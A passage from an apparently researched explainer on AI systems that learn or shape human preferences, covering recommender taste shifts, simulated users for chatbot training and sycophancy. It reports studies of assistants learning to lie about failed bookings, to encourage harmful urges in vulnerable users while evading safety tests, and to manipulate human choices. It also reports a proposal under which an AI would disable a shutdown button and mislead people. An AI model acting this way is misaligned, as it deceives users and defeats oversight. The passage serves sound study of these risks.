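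| Privileged reward | By one set of wants that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | By every set of wants he could have, all of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing passes |

An AI that optimises initial reward may change what a person wants as a side effect. This option looks the safest at first because an AI that ignores later wants seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. An AI that judges only by his initial wants will keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy he becomes.

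A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time is close to the table's real-time reward objective, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to final reward, which may explain why chat assistants flatter their users.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which the person's wants can change only once and permanently. They prove that if the AI could earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, a real-time objective will favour the change once the AI plans far enough ahead. In Alice's case, an AI that considered only the next meal would order the healthy one, because 5 is more than 3. But a short horizon can also encourage influence, because the AI then ignores delayed losses, such as the trust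 a site loses through clickbait.

### A gambler's recovery

In the conspiracy example, it is tempting to say that the user's original wants should count. The same reasoning gives an uncomfortable answer when the change is a recovery from addiction. Suppose Omar gambles every evening, and an app can either leave him alone for four months or help him stop. If it helps, he doesn't gamble during those months, and by the end he no longer wants to. Here are some invented values:

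| | A month of gambling | A month without gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Omar as a gambler | 3 | −2 |
| Omar after recovery | −4 | 4 |

Under the initial-reward objective, leaving Omar alone is worth 4 × 3 = 12 and helping him is worth 4 × −2 = −8, so the app leaves him to gamble. Under the final-reward objective, leaving him alone is still worth 12, but helping is worth 16 because all four months are scored by what Omar wants after he recovers, so the app helps.

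Final reward gives the answer most people would want, but for a poor reason. If a month of gambling were worth 5 to Omar the gambler, leaving him alone would be worth 20, so the app would choose that instead. It would also draw a recovered Omar back into gambling if it could. And we can't tell from his choices whether 3 or 5 is the right number to compare with the recovered Omar's 4, because multiplying all of the gambler's rewards by the same positive number leaves his preferences unchanged.

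ParetoUD would forbid the app to help Omar, since Omar the gambler considers help worse than no app. The same rule protects the user from conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the influence in their own example can start to look desirable if they keep the numbers and change the story, so the mathematics alone can't always identify the right objective.

Many people in Omar's position also want to stop wanting to gamble. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this directly, because it assigns rewards to events and not to changes from one reward function to another. If Omar the gambler valued losing the urge at 25, help would be worth 17 to him, which is more than 12. Initial reward, final reward and ParetoUD would then all allow the app to help. The designer would need to find out whether Omar has this wish, and his nightly gambling is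 poor evidence either way.

### Shifting tastes in recommender systems

Some of the same researchers had already studied this incentive in simulated recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represent each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

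A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted users' tastes strongly and gathered them in one region of the circle. It scored 7.49 on engagement, while a recommender that optimised only one step ahead scored 5.71. When recommendations were scored by users' original tastes, the long-term system got −0.08 and the short-term system 1.99. The short-term system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

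The researchers designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from shifting people's tastes, and they say this won't be true in every real setting. Their result shows that such a system could shift tastes, but not how often real systems do.

The best evidence from real users concerns political opinions. In a 2023 experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

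Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 |

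Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One reason may be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in their chronological feeds after the switch. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

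Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The algorithm also increased engagement, but the experiment can't show that it did so by changing people's opinions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feed can have lasting effects on its users, but much weaker evidence that real recommenders benefit from making users' tastes easier to satisfy.

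### Steering people with a learned model

An AI can also use a model of human behaviour to steer what people do without changing what they want. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in three simple games. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of each game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer the network towards a target, and tested that program on new people.

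In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices paid a small reward. A program controlled when rewards were available, but had to make exactly 25 available on each square. People chose the program's target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

In another game, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The program controlled only the order of the shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

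In the third experiment, people decided over ten rounds how much money to entrust to a partner, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. As the partner, a program trained to maximise its own earnings made significantly more than one that returned random amounts. A program trained to equalise earnings reduced the gap between the players, so the same method can also serve a cooperative aim.

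In simulations of the game with squares, the program trained on human data got the network to choose the target 76% of the time. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm got the same network to do so 58% of the time. More accurate models of people can therefore make AI systems better at manipulating people as well as at helping them.

These were short online games with tiny payments, so the results are weak evidence about major decisions. They do show a danger for inverse reinforcement learning. An AI that later studied the players' choices might infer that they liked the target square, even though another program had arranged the rewards to produce those choices.

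### People who know that an AI is learning from them

People can also change their behaviour to influence the AI. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song on Spotify so that the app won't recommend too many like it.

Suppose listening to the song is worth 2 to her, but she believes that listening would fill her next five recommendations with similar songs worth 1 each. If she skips it, she expects five songs worth 3 each. Listening is worth 2 + 5 = 7 in total and skipping is worth 15, so she skips a song she likes. A recommender that assumes she considers only the present song will infer that she dislikes it.

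Cen and colleagues tested for this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used listening time. The player chose songs the same way for everyone. The first group gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes in a session, and the second gave 6.4.

Some participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped more songs within a few seconds. They may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but they also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions had not mentioned. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use.

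A model fitted to users' likes under one algorithm may fail when the company changes the algorithm, or even just how it describes it. If users start liking different things to influence what they are shown, the model's estimates may wrongly show a change in their tastes.

People sometimes try to teach an AI even when they won't benefit. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Each of their five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

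Treiman and colleagues found that people who believed their responses would train an AI were more willing to give up money for fair splits. These participants kept doing so in a later session, even though the researchers had told them that these responses would not train anything. The researchers interpret this as a new habit. If they are right, collecting data to model a person can change that person.

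Job applicants adapt too. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) describes twelve studies with 13,342 participants, who emphasised analytical thinking more, and intuition and emotion less, when they believed an AI would assess them. They were guessing what the AI would rate highly, and may have guessed wrong.

### Penalising shifts in taste

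One proposed safeguard is to make the AI lose reward for changing people's tastes. In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to three scores for each recommendation:

- how much it appeals to the user's present tastes
- how much it would appeal to the tastes the user started with
- how much it would appeal to the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations

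Alice's burgers would do well on the first score and badly on the second. In the simulation, a long-term recommender trained on all three scores kept users much closer to their original tastes. Its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the value of its recommendations, judged by users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Part of that improvement is to be expected, because the researchers trained the system on the measure they then used to judge it.

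The system also has to estimate tastes that nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from past choices, assuming that users follow a version of the Boltzmann choice rule. The penalty still worked well with these estimates. But the network was much less accurate about a recommender trained without the penalty, where a warning matters most, than about the penalised one. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36.

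A more basic objection is that the penalty also discourages good changes. An AI tutor with this penalty would lose reward for helping a student who hates maths come to love it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "safe" shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless systems.

The comparison with random recommendations is also hard to make for existing users. The experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off doesn't return people to the opinions they would have had without it.

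### Asking for consent

A designer could instead let people decide which changes they want. A student may take a music course hoping to learn to like opera, and Omar may ask for help losing his interest in betting. The AI could then influence them in the ways they have chosen, without treating all change as harmful.

Consent is hard to rely on because people give it at a particular time and may later change their minds. In one version of Alice's story, she tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her earlier precaution useless. If it has soothed her worries in the meantime, it has also partly caused her new request.

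Asking people again at regular intervals what they want doesn't remove this problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked in someone's wants, that person may confirm them. For example, the user who has come to believe conspiracy theories would happily agree to more conspiracy content.

People may also consent to a change without knowing what it will be like, as the would-be poet does. Consent is more convincing when the person can try the change and easily reverse it. A month of opera recommendations is easier to try and reverse than a new political outlook. An AI that learns from how often people agree would have an incentive to word its questions to get a yes, so someone else should probably write them.

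### Keeping many goals within reach

The AI that Heitzig and Potham propose, which tries to increase the number of goals people can reach, avoids relying on the person's actual wants. With their suggested setting, one person's power in state s is

I(s) = log₂ of Σ over g of C_g(s)²

C_g(s) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, discounted for delay. Someone who can achieve any of four goals immediately and with certainty has a power of log₂ 4 = 2. If each goal has a 50% chance instead, the squared chances add up to 1, so their power is log₂ 1 = 0. Squaring the chances favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones.

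This removes the assistant's incentive to change Alice's tastes. If she can get either kind of meal whenever she wants, her power is the same whichever she prefers. In Omar's case, the assistant would weigh his freedom to gamble against the options he might later lose to debt, without deciding which version of Omar should be the judge.

The AI would also check instructions that might be mistakes. In one simple model, where people choose the wrong action 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%, the AI would ask for one confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. Asking for more would waste time and give people more chances to make a mistake.

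Heitzig and Potham also list less welcome consequences. The AI might mislead people about how others will behave, if the false beliefs would help people coordinate and so achieve more goals. It would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of the model it would disable a button that destroyed it, since permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for misleading people about each other, but they have not tested any of this with real people.

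The proposal still needs a human model. The AI doesn't have to know what a person wants, but it has to predict what she would do under each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, so that the AI estimates it is empowering people when it isn't. Someone also has to decide which possible goals to include.

Even if the AI models a person perfectly, she may not want her options kept open. The shoulder patient might gladly give up a dozen goals she doesn't care about for a better chance of recovery. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI learns her likely goals and gives them more weight. But if those weights change when her goals do, the AI can again raise its score by getting her to want something easier to achieve.

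## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

Most of the human models discussed so far predict a choice from a short list, such as exercising or skipping a workout. An assistant built on a language model needs a model of what a person will write next. Developers often use a second language model to play the user.

### A conversation as an MDP

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, set out how a conversation fits the mathematics. The state at turn t is everything written so far, ending with the user's latest message:

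s_t = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u_t)

The action a_t is the assistant's reply. The next state adds that reply and the user's next message. Only the message is uncertain, so the transition probabilities are

T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = P(u_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The user is the transition function. The reward can come from the user, as a thumbs-up, or from a judge who scores the whole conversation.

The state contains the full conversation, so it satisfies the Markov property automatically, as any complete history does. The user's goal is still hidden, and the assistant can only infer it from the text. For example, someone who asks for a shorter cover letter may want to draw attention away from a two-year gap in employment.

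During training, the simulated user's replies determine the state transitions. If the simulated user never loses patience, the assistant learns to respond as if no user ever will.

### How CollabLLM learns to ask questions

The usual training rewards each reply by itself, which is like planning with a discount factor of 0. A model trained this way tends to answer a vague request immediately, because a full answer looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by the conversation it leads to:

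1. The assistant writes several candidate replies to the conversation so far.
2. For each candidate, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user, and the conversation continues for a few more turns. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, and instructions to copy the style of the earlier messages.
3. A program scores each continued conversation.
4. The average score over a candidate's possible futures becomes its reward.
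5. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The score in the third step is

success at the task − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and the judge is a language model that rates how engaging the conversation was.

Suppose someone asks for help with a blog post about optimism. The assistant could write a full draft or ask who will read it. If the draft suits the wrong readers, the user has to explain and wait for a second version. Conversations that begin with a draft might earn an average reward of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.5, while those that begin with the question might average 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.3. Training would then favour the question, even though a judge who saw only the first reply might prefer the draft.

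When tested with simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model when it was only instructed to ask questions. On writing tasks, its interactivity rating rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but its documents were only slightly closer to the target text.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the model with the instruction, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test on questions that were already clear, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model.

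The study is good evidence that people liked the trained assistant, but weaker evidence that simulating the future was the reason. Wu and colleagues used only simulations to compare their method with training on immediate rewards. Participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether the assistant's questions would have made some people give up.

### Changing only the simulated user

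Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user, to find out how much the simulator matters. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

They then asked 283 people to write something with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each turn.

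| Assistant | Judges' score with the role-playing user | Judges' score with the fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained on the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant in the second row had improved by 20 points when tested with the simulated user it was trained with, but people could hardly tell it from the untrained assistant. The confidence interval, 46.5% to 54.9%, allows for a small gain, but one far smaller than in the simulation.

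On a benchmark of real users' requests, an assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Making the role-play more realistic raised this to 60% with real opening messages and to 61% with added personalities such as "impatient". An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68% of the time. Using a larger language model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but brought no significant gain for the role-playing user, perhaps because the larger role-playing model wrote more fluently without behaving more like a person.

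CollabLLM also used a role-playing user, and people did prefer the result. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM's reward directly favoured engaging conversations. A crude simulator may be enough to teach a model to ask more questions, if people like that anyway, but it seems less useful for learning how people react to particular replies. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where success depends less on the user.

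### Where simulated users differ from people

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* could still describe direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Larger ones followed within months. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators take the customer's part in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. Here is how GPT-4o, one of the simulators, compared with people:

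| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29% | 1% |
| Are polite | 15% | 49% |
| Express uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
| Switch to a new approach | 8% | 19% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might give only a first name. They were less likely to accuse the agent when it failed. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Word counts measure politeness or doubt only roughly, but the difference in completed tasks doesn't depend on them.

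Like the transitions, the reward can be wrong. When GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. The automatic check of whether a task succeeded was also unreliable. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Instructing a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features of its behaviour more realistic but worsened its overall score. Fine-tuned simulators also did badly here, including one trained on WildChat messages, which sometimes dropped its role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. That model was small, and playing a customer with a specific booking problem requires following detailed instructions. Training on real conversations doesn't make a simulator realistic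 in every setting.

A simulator may also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

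On tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of Americans. On tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39%. Some of this mismatch is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a few that the agent never completed may just have had five unlucky runs. But changing only the simulator also changed the success rate, from 67% to 76% in the most extreme case.

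Even the human participants in these two studies were playing a part, because the researchers gave them a goal and paid them to pursue it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user like this cannot decline the goal, because its willingness is an input to the simulation. It also describes an earlier study of clothes shopping in which the simulator was instructed to quit if it got too annoyed, and still did not behave like people. The most important thing to predict about the therapy patient is whether she quits, and a simulator that never quits would make almost any app look good.

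### How rational language models expect people to be

Some of these errors may come from what language models assume about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what people had chosen in nearly 10,000 problems involving gambles, such as a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10.

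When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. Part of this difference arose because the model gave a single answer to each problem, as the rule does, while the human data were percentages. But asking models for percentages only slightly weakened the pattern. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions came closer to what people had chosen.

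The same models did well at the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices. People and GPT-4o ranked someone's choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. People interpret others as fairly rational, as they did in Baker and colleagues' experiment with animated dots, and the models appear to have learned to do the same. A simulated user can therefore seem convincing to the developers who check it and still choose differently from real users.

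Those tests used 2024 models and one-off gambles. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but large, advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models discount the future more steeply than people do and are easier to nudge, so "too rational" does not describe all of their errors.

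A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat, as people do. According to the theory they tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A simulator like that could correctly predict the effect of calling something a treat but get the effect of a discount wrong. The researchers compared the models with earlier research and theory about people, not with people's answers to the same questions.

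Training a language model on human choices should make it a more realistic simulated user. The best-known attempt is Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, which Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Given a person's choices so far, Centaur generally predicted the next one better than existing psychological models, including in tasks where one choice affects the options that follow. Critics led by Sabrina Namazova accepted that result but found that when Centaur generated a whole series of choices by itself, as a simulated user must, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation model of Minecraft players had a similar weakness over a whole game.

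### Training for a thumbs-up

An assistant can also learn from whether users approve of its replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of harmful replies. They started with a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

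| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
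| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a few users reward bad advice. The assistant could see a short description of each user, and the descriptions of these few suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. When these users made up just 2% of the total, the assistant still learned to encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

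Ordinary safety tests were poor at detecting this. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the model's scores for flattery and toxic language were the same after training as before.

Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. With this filtering, however, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to notice.

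Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward harmful advice, so their experiment cannot show how common such people are. It shows that a model can learn to identify them during training if they exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them. The researchers argue that this is enough for concern because a small minority of real users plausibly give feedback like this. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

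Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Neither case involved an assistant singling out vulnerable users, which has so far been found only in simulation.

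### Can a wrong model make flattery stable?

In the therapy setting, flattery earned more approval from some users. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can persist even when honesty earns more approval.

Their AI can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The AI doesn't know these numbers, and its model of users has only one parameter, θ:

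- chance of approval for agreeing = θ
- chance of approval for honesty = 1 − θ

The model therefore cannot represent users who usually approve of both. If q is the share of replies in which the AI agrees, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = q × p_S + (1 − q) × (1 − p_H)

Suppose that users approve of honesty 90% of the time and of agreement 70% of the time. An AI with a correct model would be honest. With the one-parameter model, what it concludes depends on what it has been doing:

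| Share of replies that agree | Best-fitting θ | Reply that looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | Honesty |
| 50% | 0.40 | Honesty |
| 90% | 0.64 | Agreement |
| 100% | 0.70 | Agreement |

An AI that starts out honest stays honest, and one that agrees more than two-thirds of the time moves towards always agreeing. Trying honesty in one reply out of ten doesn't rescue it, although those replies do better, because the model has to explain all the approval with one number. If users approve of both less than half the time, each kind of reply makes the other look better, so the AI keeps switching. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting outcome when

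p_H > 0.5 > p_S

which is a much stricter condition than p_H > p_S.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the single parameter. Using one parameter would be correct if people always compared an agreeable reply with an honest one and picked the better, because the two probabilities would then add up to 1. In that case, though, θ would equal p_S whatever the AI did, and the trap would disappear. The trap arises only if users approve or disapprove of each reply separately and the AI can't represent this. A large neural network trained to predict approval could easily learn two separate numbers. The training that Williams and colleagues used adjusts the replies directly, without fitting a model of users.

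Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on six language models. Each model chose between agreement and honesty 50 times in a row and could see the results of its last ten choices. The models were reliably honest in roughly the region the theory predicts, varied a lot between runs when both replies usually earned approval, and switched often when neither did. But a model that repeated whatever had just earned approval, and switched after a failure, would also produce long streaks of one reply when both usually earned approval and frequent switching when neither did. The match therefore doesn't show that the models held the one-parameter belief. The experiment also didn't change the models' weights, so it is evidence about how they respond to feedback within a conversation, not about how training makes them sycophantic.

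The two accounts suggest different remedies. If users or paid raters approve of flattery more than honesty, even an AI with a perfect model of them will learn to flatter, and developers have to change what they reward. If honesty already earns more approval and the AI flatters anyway, a better model of users might fix the problem. A developer can begin to tell these cases apart by measuring how often people approve of flattering and honest replies to the same mistaken claim.
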